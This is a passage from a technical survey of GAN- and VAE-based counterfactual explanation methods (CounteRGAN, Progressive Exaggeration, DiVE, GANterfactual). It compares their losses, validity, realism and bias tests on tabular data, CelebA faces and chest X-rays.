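Their arrest example illustrates the first case, though they use it to audit the classifier and let every feature change. For a 24-year-old man with three earlier offences, CounteRGAN's counterfactual makes him six years older with two fewer offences. People with that profile exist, but he can't erase his record. The version without gradients also changes his race to white, which the researchers take as a sign that the classifier is probably biased. That inference is shaky because this version learns from whole records weighted by their scores, so it can pick up race from features that correlate with high scores even if the classifier doesn't use race. Changing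 only his race and running the classifier again would show whether race affects his score.

For the diabetes data, Nemirovsky and colleagues treat age, number of pregnancies and a measure of family history as immutable. They generate the counterfactual as usual and then cancel any change to these features, so neither the classifier nor the discriminator evaluates the final record. In the loan example from the first section, suppose the generator adds 6.4 years to both the applicant's age and years in work, which gives the realistic approved record in the table there. Cancelling the change in age leaves a 22-year-old with 10.4 years in work and a score of 0.636. The bank refuses this applicant, and the record is unrealistic because it implies that they started work before turning twelve.

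Zhou and colleagues criticise this repair and instead block changes to immutable features during training. Hellemans and colleagues let each user choose which features may change. They give this choice to the generator as an input and train it on random choices so that it learns to handle any of them. They still reset forbidden changes afterwards, but the generator takes into account which changes will be kept. Across four datasets, this produced more valid counterfactuals than a version without the extra input, which resembles CounteRGAN. The advantage was greatest when the user fixed many features.

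### Tests by other groups

The original CounteRGAN paper did not report the share of valid counterfactuals. Sahatova, De Smedt and Lu measured it in 2025 in *Robustness Analysis of Counterfactual Explanations from Generative Models*, which compared CounteRGAN with REVISE on digits.

| | CounteRGAN | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 to 8 (Sahatova and colleagues) | 15% | REVISE, 100% |
| Digits, five other classes to 8 (Sahatova and colleagues) | 47% | REVISE, 100% |
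| Health-app users (Chien and colleagues) | 29% | Gradient search, 16% |
| Diabetes (Zhou and colleagues) | 66% | DiCE, 97% |
| Radar signals (Zhou and colleagues) | 56% | DiCE, 96% |
| Breast cancer (Zhou and colleagues) | 68% | SCGAN, 92–96% |

The results on digits are surprisingly poor given the gain of 0.80 in the original experiment. Turning a 1 into an 8 requires a lot of new ink, which the penalties discourage, and the conflict between discriminator and classifier may also contribute. The loss settings could also explain much of the difference. Zhou and colleagues were testing their own competing method, and started from only five people or signals per dataset. They report CounteRGAN's validity on diabetes as 92 per cent in their text, but give that figure for SCGAN in their table.

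Chien and colleagues' result is the only one in the table that favours CounteRGAN. They looked for changes that would keep birth attendants using a training app for at least 90 days. CounteRGAN changed the prediction for nearly twice as many users as the gradient search, but its successful changes were much larger, averaging 1.68 against 0.07 for the gradient search. In their printed example, three of the five largest changes are to a user's first 15 or 30 active days, which someone who has already stopped using the app can't alter. All five also raise a feature from 1.0 to between 1.17 and 1.30. If 1.0 is the highest value in the data, as their scaling suggests, the new values are higher than any user reached.

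Several groups also found that CounteRGAN changes too many features. Zhou and colleagues found that it changed an average of 22 out of 34 features in radar data and 426 out of more than 500 in breast cancer data. They partly blame the squared penalty, which tolerates many small changes, but they had set its weight to zero in these runs. A more likely cause is that a network with a continuous output rarely returns exactly zero. *Generating Sparse Counterfactual Explanations For Multivariate Time Series* (2022) describes the same problem in time series with several variables. *TriShGAN* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a generator with separate outputs for increases and decreases, each cut off at zero. When both outputs are zero, the value does not change.

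CounteRGAN's counterfactuals were also fragile. When Sahatova and colleagues added slight noise to the digits from five classes, CounteRGAN's validity fell to between 36 and 43 per cent, depending on the amount of noise. After they retrained the classifier, 37 per cent of CounteRGAN's original counterfactuals were valid, compared with 95 per cent of REVISE's. However, CounteRGAN's counterfactuals for nearly identical images resembled each other more than REVISE's did, because REVISE runs a new search for each image, which can take a different path each time.

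Ma and colleagues try to move counterfactuals further from the boundary with an additional loss,

$$\max\bigl(0,\;d(x_{\text{cf}},\text{original class})-d(x_{\text{cf}},\text{target class})+\gamma\bigr),$$

where $d$ is the average distance to examples of each class and $\gamma$ is a margin. They report more robust counterfactuals on four datasets. But lowering this loss as printed draws the counterfactual towards the class it should leave, so either the formula has the two classes the wrong way round or the improvement has another cause.

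## Progressive Exaggeration and DiVE: a GAN and a VAE explain the same face classifiers

Progressive Exaggeration produces a series of images, whereas CounteRGAN returns a single altered input and doesn't let the user adjust the size of the change. For example, a face that a classifier scores as "not smiling" gradually acquires a smile, and each image in the series should get a particular score. *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2019) presents the method, which uses a conditional GAN. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, 2021) presents DiVE, which explains the same kinds of classifier with a VAE.

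Both groups used CelebA, which contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "male". Both explained classifiers for two of these labels, "smiling" and "young", with images of 128 by 128 pixels, so their results allow a fairly direct comparison of a GAN with a VAE.

### A series of images with chosen scores

Progressive Exaggeration divides the classifier's scores from 0 to 1 into equal bins, and the GAN's condition is the number of a bin. With ten bins, a face that scores 0.15 is in bin 2. To see the same face with a score of 0.85, one encodes it and decodes the result with the number of bin 9. Going through all the bins gives the series. If $t$ is the requested score and $c(t)$ its bin, the counterfactual is

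$$x_t=G\bigl(E(x),c(t)\bigr).$$

Three losses train the encoder $E$ and the generator $G$. The adversarial loss uses a discriminator $D$ that receives an image together with a bin number. The discriminator minimises

$$\mathbb E\bigl[\max(0,\,1-D(x,c(f(x))))\bigr]+\mathbb E\bigl[\max(0,\,1+D(x_t,c(t)))\bigr],$$

while the generator tries to raise $D(x_t,c(t))$. The bin of a real image comes from the classifier's own score for it. A face generated for bin 9 must therefore pass for a real face that the classifier scores between 0.8 and 0.9. This is stricter than CounteRGAN's discriminator, which compares counterfactuals with the whole dataset.

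The classifier-agreement loss compares the requested score with the score that the fixed classifier gives the generated image:

$$t\log\frac{t}{f(x_t)}+(1-t)\log\frac{1-t}{1-f(x_t)}.$$

If the request is 0.8, the loss is zero when the classifier returns 0.8 and about 0.19 when it returns 0.5. This training step needs the classifier's gradients.

The reconstruction loss has two parts:

$$\bigl\|x-G(E(x),c(f(x)))\bigr\|_1+\bigl\|x-G(E(x_t),c(f(x)))\bigr\|_1.$$

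Encoding a face and decoding it with its own bin should return the same face. Encoding the altered face and decoding it with the original bin should also return the original face, which discourages the generator from discarding the person's identity. The encoder is trained together with the generator, so the method needs no GAN inversion.

Singla and colleagues weighted the reconstruction loss at 100 and the other two losses at 1. They then removed the losses one at a time for the "young" classifier. The table's last column gives the share of counterfactuals that a face-recognition network still matches to the original person.

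| | FID | Same person |
|---|---|---|
| All three losses | 53.4 | 72.2% |
| Without the adversarial loss | 67.2 | 99.8% |
| Without classifier agreement | 44.9 | 99.4% |
| Without reconstruction | 72.2 | 0.0% |

Without the classifier-agreement loss, the images look more realistic and nearly always show the same person, probably because little in the training pushes the generator to alter the face. A method that changed nothing would score well on both realism and identity, so these scores mean little without knowing how often the classifier's decision changed. The losses also compete with each other. When Singla and colleagues raised the adversarial weight to 100, FID improved to 44.3, but only 18 per cent of the faces still matched the originals.

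With the standard weights, the classifier's actual scores followed the requested ones almost perfectly for "young" and less closely for "smiling". Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, could also see the changes. When they compared two images from opposite ends of a series, they picked the younger face in 94 per cent of cases and the bigger smile in 89.5 per cent. When asked which feature was changing (age, smile, hairstyle or beard), they recognised the smile in 99 per cent of cases but a change in the fringe in only 50 per cent.

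### Several searches in one latent space

Progressive Exaggeration shows only one way to alter a face to change the classifier's decision, and it requires training a new GAN for every classifier. DiVE trains its VAE once, without labels, and then searches the latent space for several different counterfactuals at the same time.

The search works best if each latent dimension controls one recognisable attribute, such as hair colour or the width of the smile. A latent space like this is called disentangled. Rodríguez and colleagues use the β-TCVAE, which changes the penalty for distance from the prior. The section on C-CHVAE split the average penalty into the information in the codes and the mismatch between all the codes and the prior. The β-TCVAE splits the mismatch further:

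$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Bigl(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Bigr)+\sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\bigr).$$

The first term on the right is zero only if the dimensions vary independently. The β-TCVAE gives extra weight only to this term, so it encourages independence without forcing the codes to carry less information about each image.

For a face with code $z$, DiVE looks for $n$ changes $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_n$ that minimise

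$$\sum_i\Bigl[\ell\bigl(f(G(z+\varepsilon_i)),y'\bigr)+\lambda\bigl(\|x-G(z+\varepsilon_i)\|_1+\gamma\|\varepsilon_i\|_1\bigr)\Bigr]+\alpha\sqrt{\sum_{i\ne j}\cos^2(\varepsilon_i,\varepsilon_j)}.$$

The classifier loss and the distance between images also appear in REVISE. The term with $\gamma$ keeps most latent dimensions unchanged. The last term penalises changes that point in the same direction. For example, the changes (1, 0) and (2, 0) have a cosine of 1 and get the full penalty, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0 and get none. The search runs gradient descent for at most 20 steps.

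### Blocking the obvious explanation

Suppose a classifier labels a face as not smiling, and the counterfactual is the same face with a smile. Rodríguez and colleagues call this explanation trivial, because any working smile classifier would label the new face as smiling. A counterfactual that changes the hair colour but not the mouth, and is still labelled "smiling", would show a developer that something is wrong with the classifier.

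The diversity term can't prevent trivial explanations, because a smile may occupy several latent dimensions. Different searches can then all add a smile, each in its own way. DiVE therefore measures how strongly each dimension influences the classifier and restricts which ones a search may change. The measure is the Fisher information matrix,

$$F=\mathbb E\bigl[\nabla_z\log p(y\mid z)\,\nabla_z\log p(y\mid z)^\top\bigr],$$

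where $p(y\mid z)$ is the probability that the classifier gives label $y$ for the image decoded from $z$. With two labels, let $p$ be the probability of "smiling" and $s$ its log-odds. Averaging over the labels then gives

$$F=\mathbb E\bigl[p(1-p)\,\nabla_z s\,\nabla_z s^\top\bigr].$$

A dimension has a large entry on the diagonal if small changes to it move the log-odds a lot. At $p=0.5$, a mouth dimension that changes the log-odds by 4 per unit has an entry of 4, and a hair dimension that changes them by 1 per unit has an entry of 0.25.

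The simpler version of DiVE sorts the 128 dimensions by these entries, splits the list into groups, and freezes a different group in each search. When the most influential group is frozen, the search has to change the decision through other dimensions. Because this grouping can separate related dimensions, a second version also uses the off-diagonal entries, which are large when two dimensions influence the classifier together. It clusters such dimensions and lets each search change only one cluster.

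Both versions assume that the most influential dimensions represent the attribute the classifier is supposed to detect. This can be false for a badly biased classifier. If gender affects a smile classifier more than the mouth does, the most influential group contains gender, and freezing that group hides the bias. The other searches can still reveal the bias, so a user of DiVE should look at the whole set of counterfactuals.

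### Why pixel losses blur

The table compares the two methods with xGEM, the forerunner of REVISE. "Improved xGEM" uses DiVE's network architecture. Rodríguez and colleagues also trained a version of DiVE that measures reconstruction error pixel by pixel instead of using the full method's perceptual loss.

| | FID, "smiling" | FID, "young" | Same person, "smiling" | Same person, "young" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
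| xGEM | 106.3 | 117.9 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Improved xGEM | 66.9 | 59.5 | 91.2% | 97.4% |
| Progressive Exaggeration | 35.8 | 53.4 | 85.3% | 72.2% |
| DiVE, pixel loss | 55.9 | 47.7 | – | – |
| DiVE, perceptual loss | 29.4 | 33.8 | 97.3% | 98.2% |

Singla and colleagues used a weak xGEM baseline. They took a VAE designed for 64 by 64 pixel images, kept its default settings and stretched it to 128 by 128. They attributed the poor images to the VAE, since VAEs are known for blur, but a better network alone lowered the FID for "smiling" from 106.3 to 66.9. Replacing the pixel loss in DiVE nearly halved the FID, from 55.9 to 29.4, so most of the remaining blur came from the loss rather than the VAE itself.

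A simple example shows how a pixel loss causes blur. Suppose two equally common training images have the same code and differ only in which of two neighbouring pixels contains a strand of hair. Those pixels have the values (1, 0) in one image and (0, 1) in the other. The decoder can return only one image for the code, and the code doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two apart.

| Decoder's output | Average squared pixel error | Average squared contrast error |
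|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 |

Either sharp image is exactly right half the time and wrong by 1 in both pixels the other half, for an average squared error of 1. The grey average is always wrong by 0.5 in each pixel, for a total squared error of 0.5. Training with squared pixel error therefore leads to a grey smear that appears in neither image. With absolute error, all three outputs tie at 1, so the sharp images still have no advantage.

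A perceptual loss runs the original and the reconstruction through a network already trained on images and compares the values inside that network. Many of these values respond to edges and textures and depend less on their exact position. The last column of the table imitates this with one feature, contrast, which is the difference in brightness between the two pixels. Both real images have a contrast of 1 and the smear has a contrast of 0, so the smear now has the largest error. A GAN's discriminator can similarly reject the smear because no real image contains one.

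FID may exaggerate the improvement. Like the perceptual loss, it compares values inside a network trained on images, so training with that loss comes close to training for a better FID.

### A search that often failed

In *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) reran DiVE because Rodríguez and colleagues hadn't reported how often it changed the classifier's decision. For "smiling", DiVE changed the decision for only 44.6 per cent of images. This is hard to reconcile with the DiVE paper's statement that the search finds more than 90 per cent of counterfactuals within 20 steps. With 100 steps, the rate rose to 92.0 per cent for "smiling" and 93.4 per cent for "young".

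The longer search worsened DiVE's scores. For "smiling", its FID was 36.8, practically the same as the GAN's 35.8, and the share of faces that still matched the original person fell from 97.3 to 73.4 per cent. For "young", that share fell from 98.2 to 52.2 per cent, well below the GAN's 72.2, although DiVE's FID of 39.9 was still better than the GAN's 53.4. Only successful counterfactuals count towards these scores, so the original results probably describe the faces that were easiest to change. FID also tends to be worse with fewer images, so the longer search's extra successes should have helped its FID.

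Jeanneret and colleagues were promoting a rival diffusion method, and they didn't rerun the GAN. DiVE's lead over the GAN is therefore doubtful for "smiling", but nobody has shown that the GAN is better at an equal success rate. The GAN's FID figures in the DiVE paper match those of Singla and colleagues to the decimal, so Rodríguez and colleagues apparently copied them. The overall figures also cover different sets of images, since the GAN's includes images from the whole range of scores, some of them barely changed, while DiVE's includes only counterfactuals that changed the decision. On images that the classifier scored above 0.9 for "smiling", DiVE's FID was 30.6 and the GAN's was 46.9.

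The measure of identity also depends on a fixed similarity threshold for counting two faces as the same person, so a tiny difference can turn a match into a failure. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes a later score that avoids this by reporting the similarity itself.

DiVE's counterfactuals were also less varied than its diversity term suggests. Jeanneret and colleagues measured the average perceptual distance between images from five runs. DiVE scored 0.044 and its clustering version 0.086, while their diffusion model scored 0.213 without a diversity term. But the measure counts every visible difference, including those that don't matter to the classifier.

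### What counts as a non-trivial explanation

Rodríguez and colleagues identified non-trivial explanations automatically with an "oracle", a second network that predicts the CelebA attributes and is based on a face-recognition network trained on far more images than the classifier was. A counterfactual is non-trivial if it changes the classifier's decision but the oracle's prediction does not match the new decision, for example if the classifier now predicts "old" and the oracle still predicts "young". The oracle's predictions are also used to count how many of the 40 attributes have changed. The table gives the results for the "young" classifier.

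| | Non-trivial | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | 5.1% | 3.74 |
| Improved xGEM | 18.6% | 6.92 |
| Improved xGEM with a β-TCVAE | 34.6% | 6.70 |
| DiVE | 43.5% | 4.81 |
| DiVE, freezing sorted groups | 43.0% | 4.82 |
| DiVE, clusters | 51.1% | 4.58 |

The disentangled latent space added 16 percentage points to improved xGEM, a large part of the gain. Freezing sorted groups made no difference here, while clustering added about 8 points.

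The GAN's 5.1 per cent follows from its design. Its discriminator accepts a face as old only if it resembles real faces that the classifier labels as old, and if the classifier is accurate, most of those people do look old. The oracle and the classifier agree on about 95 per cent of the GAN's counterfactuals, as they usually should for good counterfactuals by Freiesleben's standard from the first section. The classifier gets non-trivial explanations wrong, so Freiesleben would call them adversarial examples.

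Someone who wants to know what the classifier associates with old age may therefore prefer the GAN, while a developer looking for errors may prefer DiVE. But the non-trivial rate is useful to the developer only if the images are also realistic. An ordinary adversarial attack that adds faint noise could score close to 100 per cent, because it would change the classifier's decision but probably not the oracle's. The rate also rises whenever the oracle makes a mistake.

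Rodríguez and colleagues checked the oracle with 20 people, who saw counterfactuals and said whether the attribute was present. This time the methods hardly differed. According to the people's answers, 38.4 per cent of improved xGEM's counterfactuals were non-trivial, compared with 38.7 per cent of plain DiVE's and 41.9 per cent of those from DiVE with clusters. If each method contributed about 160 images, chance could easily produce a gap of 3.5 points. The correlation between people and oracle was statistically significant but weak, between 0.17 and 0.37 depending on the method. The test didn't include the GAN, so no human judgement supports the contrast between 5.1 and 51.1 per cent.

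The number of changed attributes is also hard to interpret. Rodríguez and colleagues prefer a low number because they expect explanations with fewer changes to be easier to act on. Jeanneret and colleagues object that a method that reveals every attribute the classifier wrongly relies on must change many of them. A method that can edit only the smile would score better without revealing any of these attributes.

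### A smile classifier that also looks at gender

Singla and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals reveal a known bias in a classifier. They trained one smile classifier on a selection of CelebA in which all the smiling people were men, and another on data balanced by gender. If the biased classifier relies on gender, its counterfactuals should change the person's gender along with the smile. Rodríguez and colleagues repeated the test with DiVE. The table shows how often the gender changed, according to an oracle.

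| | Progressive Exaggeration | Improved xGEM | DiVE | Reference value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased classifier, target "smiling" | 12% | 29% | 22% | 75% |
| Balanced classifier, target "smiling" | 7% | 13% | 10% | 4% |
| Biased classifier, target "not smiling" | 35% | 33% | 36% | 67% |
| Balanced classifier, target "not smiling" | 8% | 15% | 7% | 0% |

All three methods changed gender more often for the biased classifier, but for the target "smiling" the increase was only 5 points for the GAN, 12 for DiVE and 16 for improved xGEM. Comparing the two classifiers is more informative than looking at either number alone, because a generator may sometimes change gender for reasons unrelated to the classifier. In practice, however, someone who suspects a bias has no unbiased copy of the classifier to compare with.

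The reference value may make the methods look worse than they are. For the target "smiling", Rodríguez and colleagues computed it as the difference between the classifier's accuracy on smiling men and on smiling women, so 95 per cent for men and 20 per cent for women would give 75. That measures the classifier's bias, but a perfect explanation method wouldn't necessarily change gender in 75 per cent of cases.

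Given equal numbers of smiling men, smiling women, unsmiling men and unsmiling women, a hypothetical classifier labels only the smiling men "smiling". Its accuracy on smiling faces is 100 per cent for men and zero for women, so the reference value is 100 per cent. To change the label of faces in the other three groups, a perfect method would have to turn the women into men, but would only have to add a smile to the unsmiling men. It would therefore change gender in 67 per cent of these cases, which is below the reference value.

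The methods also seem to have started from different faces. After the change towards "smiling", 52 per cent of the GAN's faces were male and 12 per cent had changed gender, so at most 64 per cent were male at the start. For DiVE, 89 per cent were male after the change and 22 per cent had changed gender, so at least 67 per cent were male at the start. The GAN's results again match those of Singla and colleagues exactly, which suggests Rodríguez and colleagues copied these too.

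DiVE's high share of men is odd, because a classifier that links smiling with men should put mostly women in the group "not smiling". The share is probably high because the test counted only successful counterfactuals. Changing the prediction is easier for a man who needs only a smile than for a woman who may have to change gender, so the search may have failed more often for women. If so, the 22 per cent figure understates how much the classifier relies on gender.

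People rarely noticed the bias in the GAN's images. Participants on Mechanical Turk saw series of images for both classifiers and had to choose whether "smile" or "smile and gender" was changing. For the biased classifier, they chose "smile and gender" 12.5 per cent of the time. Singla and colleagues report an accuracy of 93.75 per cent for this task, but they treated "smile" as the correct answer for both classifiers, so missing the bias counted as a success. They note that the oracle found about as many gender changes as the participants did. Participants therefore probably missed the bias because most of the images contained no visible sign of it.

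### Did the classifier or the generator cause the change?

When a counterfactual changes two attributes at once, the image doesn't show which one affected the classifier. Suppose one direction in the latent space adds one unit of smile and half a unit of lipstick, because smiling people in the training photographs wear lipstick more often. One classifier's log-odds are 2 × smile, and another's are smile + 2 × lipstick. A step in this direction raises both by 2. If the search can move only in this direction, it returns the same smiling face with more lipstick for both classifiers, although lipstick has no effect on the first.

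Attributes that change together in this way are entangled. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) found that requests to change a smile, eye colour or hair often also altered the clothing or background. Even a small side effect can mislead. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a person who falls just short of the classifier's boundary for "old". A generator changes some other attribute but also ages the face slightly. The ageing pushes the person over the boundary, so the explanation identifies the wrong attribute as the cause.

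Entanglement can also hide what a classifier does. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), researchers tried to add beards to women's faces, a combination that is very rare in CelebA. A method that followed the correlations in the data changed the classifier's decision for only 1.3 per cent of the faces, while a method less bound by them changed it for 74.8 per cent. A generator that follows the correlations would therefore reveal little about how a beard classifier classifies women's faces.

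The GAN's training data create a further problem in the gender test. According to Rodríguez and colleagues, Progressive Exaggeration trains its generator on the same data as the classifier. For the biased classifier, those data would have included smiles only on men, so the GAN could have learned to change gender along with the smile even if the classifier had ignored gender. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that a GAN reproduces biases in its training data. DiVE's VAE wasn't trained on the biased selection, so its gender changes are better evidence about the classifier, though not conclusive, because "smiling" and "male" may also be correlated in the full CelebA data. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) raises the same concern about medical images, warning that a counterfactual may reflect the generator's built-in tendencies as well as the classifier.

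An oracle trained on CelebA labels can't separate the two causes, because it may have learned the same correlations. If it associates smiles with lipstick, it may report new lipstick when only the smile has changed. Jeanneret and colleagues show that many CelebA attributes are correlated and propose a score that takes this into account, the correlation difference:

$$\mathrm{CD}=\sum_a\bigl|c_{qa}-c^{M}_{qa}\bigr|.$$

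Here $c_{qa}$ is the correlation between the target attribute $q$ and another attribute $a$ in the dataset's labels, and $c^{M}_{qa}$ is the correlation between the changes that method $M$ makes to them. A lower score is better. Their diffusion model and DiVE scored almost the same, at 2.30 and 2.36, although for "smiling" DiVE changed 4.63 attributes on average and the diffusion model changed 3.72.

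The score corrects the preference for few changes but has its own serious flaw. It compares the generated images with the dataset, and its formula doesn't include the classifier. A generator that adds lipstick to smiling faces at the rate found in the dataset gets a good score even when lipstick has no effect on the classifier's output.

DiVE relies on disentangling the latent space, but Rodríguez and colleagues concede that unlabeled data can't in general determine the true underlying attributes. Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues (2021) extended Progressive Exaggeration in another way in *DISSECT*. They object that such methods usually assume a single path across the decision boundary. If a skin cancer classifier relies on both the shape of a lesion and a surgeon's pen marks, a single series of images might change only the lesion and fail to show that the classifier also uses the marks.

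DISSECT's generator therefore receives a concept number along with the target score. Another network predicts this number from the images before and after the change, and the generator learns to make the prediction easy. This produces several series that look clearly different from one another. It doesn't ensure that each series changes only one attribute, because a series that always changes smile and lipstick together is just as easy to recognise.

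In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024) allow the image to change only inside a region chosen in advance. They argue that changes scattered across a picture invite confirmation bias, since viewers can pick out whichever change they expected. With the constraint, if altering only the hair makes a classifier predict a smile, the mouth can't be the reason. But this wouldn't separate a smile from lipstick, because both occupy the same region.

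Artificial data can give a clearer answer. Rodríguez and colleagues also tested DiVE on small images of letters in more than 1,000 fonts. They trained a classifier on 16 characters, each with its own group of fonts, so it could learn to identify a letter by its font. They trained the VAE on 32 other characters, so it couldn't learn which fonts belonged to which of the 16. DiVE still found counterfactuals that the classifier, but not the oracle, labeled as a different letter, and it did so more successfully than improved xGEM. When such a counterfactual changes only the font, the classifier's error can't come from a link between font and letter in the VAE's training data. Photographs of faces don't allow such a clean separation, because every smile appears together with a particular person's other features.

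## Chest X-rays: GAN counterfactuals tested on lay people and doctors

Most people can see whether a face has gained a smile, but few know what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray, so a patient is unlikely to notice when a counterfactual X-ray is wrong. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) designed a GAN for viewers without medical training and tested its explanations on 118 people, only eight of whom reported experience in health care.

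### Translating pneumonia into healthy lungs

GANterfactual extends CycleGAN, a GAN that learns to translate images from one group to another without matched pairs. This suits medicine, because hospitals rarely have two X-rays of a patient that differ only in the disease. CycleGAN trains two generators together. Here, $G_H$ turns X-rays with pneumonia into healthy ones, and $G_P$ does the reverse. Each generator has its own discriminator, which compares the output with real X-rays from the target group.

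The discriminators alone would accept any convincing healthy X-ray, even one of a different patient. CycleGAN therefore adds a cycle loss:

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\bigl\|G_P(G_H(x))-x\bigr\|_1+\mathbb E_{x\sim H}\bigl\|G_H(G_P(x))-x\bigr\|_1,$$

where $P$ and $H$ are the X-rays with and without pneumonia. Translating an X-ray and then translating it back should return the original. An identity loss also penalises a generator for altering an X-ray that already belongs to its target group.

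None of these losses involves the classifier. A plain CycleGAN learns how the two groups in the dataset differ, while the classifier may rely on something else. Mertes and colleagues therefore add a classifier loss. If $f(x)$ is the classifier's probability of pneumonia, the loss is

$$2\,\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\bigl[f(G_H(x))^2\bigr]+2\,\mathbb E_{x\sim H}\bigl[(1-f(G_P(x)))^2\bigr].$$

A translated X-ray with a pneumonia probability of 0.4 counts as healthy but still adds 0.32 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.05 adds only 0.005. Training therefore pushes the images well past the decision boundary. The researchers wanted this because lay people can see strong changes more easily, though the researchers concede that experts may find the changes exaggerated.

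The classifier was a fairly simple network with an accuracy of 91.7 per cent. GANterfactual changed its decision for 94.7 per cent of the test images, while a plain CycleGAN did so for only 37.8 per cent. GANterfactual succeeded for 99.8 per cent of the healthy X-rays but for only 87.2 per cent of those showing pneumonia. The researchers had left out X-rays with other abnormalities, which made the task easier than it would be in a hospital.

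### What the lay people learned

Mertes and colleagues recruited native English speakers through Clickworker, a website for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to one type of explanation. One group saw counterfactuals. The other two saw heat maps, made by LIME for one group and LRP for the other, which mark the areas that mattered most to the classifier's decision. LIME fits a simple model that approximates the classifier and highlights patches of the image. LRP traces the decision back through the network's neurons to individual pixels.

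Each participant saw 12 X-rays. A slider blended the original X-ray into the counterfactual or laid the heat map over the original. Participants gave their own diagnosis first, because people in a pilot study had tended to assume that the classifier reasoned as they did. They then predicted the classifier's decision, rated their confidence, and were shown the actual decision. Those who predicted at least two thirds of the decisions correctly received a bonus. Afterwards, participants described in their own words what they thought the classifier based its decisions on and filled in questionnaires.

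The table shows the advantage of counterfactuals over each heat map, in standard deviations.

| | Over LRP | Over LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the classifier's decisions | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Describing what the classifier looks for | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Confidence in the predictions | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Confidence in detecting pneumonia in future | 0.78 | 0.66 |
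| Trust in the classifier | 0.58 | not significant |

An advantage of 1.5 standard deviations means that, if the scores are normally distributed, the average participant with counterfactuals did better than about 93 per cent of those with heat maps. Participants with counterfactuals were also more confident only when their predictions were right. They felt less angry and more relaxed than the LRP group, but their differences from the LIME group were not significant.

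However, the prediction task strongly favoured counterfactuals. The classifier has only two labels, and it always gives a valid counterfactual the opposite label to the original. If moving the slider makes the lungs cloudier, the classifier must have labelled the original healthy. Participants who noticed this could predict the decisions without knowing which features the classifier uses, and the feedback after each X-ray made the pattern easy to learn. The heat maps contained no such clue, because the researchers had removed the areas that counted against the decision. A stricter test would ask people to predict decisions on new X-rays without any explanation.

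The written descriptions are better evidence of understanding. Participants got a full point for naming cloudiness, white areas or shadows in the lungs as the sign of pneumonia, and another for naming their absence as the sign of health. People who had seen heat maps often named places instead, such as the abdomen or the spine. Pneumonia shows up mainly as a change in texture, and a heat map can show where the change is but not what it looks like. Mertes and colleagues caution that counterfactuals may have a smaller advantage when an object's position matters more than texture.

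The trust result for LIME is unclear because the paper reports a t statistic of −0.29 with a p-value of 0.07. A t statistic that small corresponds to a p-value of about 0.8, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

### Findings that appear, disappear or hide

The classifier loss does not fix two weaknesses of CycleGAN that matter in medicine. *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) demonstrated one of them by training CycleGANs to translate one type of brain MRI scan into another. The translation should change the look of the tissue but leave any tumour in place. Half of the source scans contained a tumour in all 11 models' training data, while the share of target scans with a tumour varied from 0 to 100 per cent between models.

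A separate classifier detected tumours in the translations more often when the target scans contained more tumours. A CycleGAN trained only on healthy target scans removed tumours, and one trained only on tumorous target scans added tumours to healthy brains. The classifier was only 80 per cent accurate, but the changes are also visible in the printed scans.

This happens because the discriminator rewards the generator for matching the target group as a whole. Suppose monitoring wires appear in 40 per cent of X-rays with pneumonia and in 5 per cent of healthy ones. If $G_P$ adds pneumonia but leaves the wires unchanged, only 5 per cent of its outputs contain wires. By the formula in the first section, the best discriminator that uses only the wires gives an X-ray with wires a probability of $0.40/(0.40+0.05)\approx0.89$ of being real. Without wires, the probability is $0.60/(0.60+0.95)\approx0.39$.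 The generator can therefore improve its score by adding wires, even if they make no difference to the classifier. A viewer might then conclude that the classifier treats wires as a sign of pneumonia.

Cohen and colleagues also tested two methods that train on matched pairs. A conditional GAN preserved tumours more reliably, but its pixel errors still varied with the share of tumours in the training data. A network trained only to reduce pixel error was the least biased, though it failed on tumours when its training data contained none. Counterfactual methods can rarely use either method because they usually lack matched pairs. Cohen and colleagues advise doctors not to interpret translated images directly without tools to verify the translation.

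The cycle loss may not prevent such changes, even though it requires the second generator to restore the original. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that CycleGAN can meet this requirement by hiding information about the original in faint patterns. Suppose $G_H$ removes a cloudy patch from the left lung. Many X-rays with pneumonia could lead to the same healthy X-ray, so $G_P$ normally couldn't determine where the patch had been. But if $G_H$ changes the brightness of some pixels very slightly, in a pattern that depends on the patch's position, $G_P$ can learn to use the pattern to put the patch back. The cycle loss is then low even though the patch's position is no longer visible in the healthy X-ray.

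These patterns resemble adversarial examples. *Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) notes that Chu and colleagues made this connection and argued that the cycle loss makes CycleGAN especially vulnerable to attack. GANterfactual may run a further risk because its generators also receive gradients from the classifier. They could learn faint patterns that change the classifier's decision, while the visible clouding contributes little to that change. One could check for this by blurring the counterfactual slightly and running the classifier again.

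*Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, suggests adding a reconstruction loss for specific areas of the image when annotations are available. The X-ray version of Progressive Exaggeration uses such a loss.

### Preserving anatomy and pacemakers

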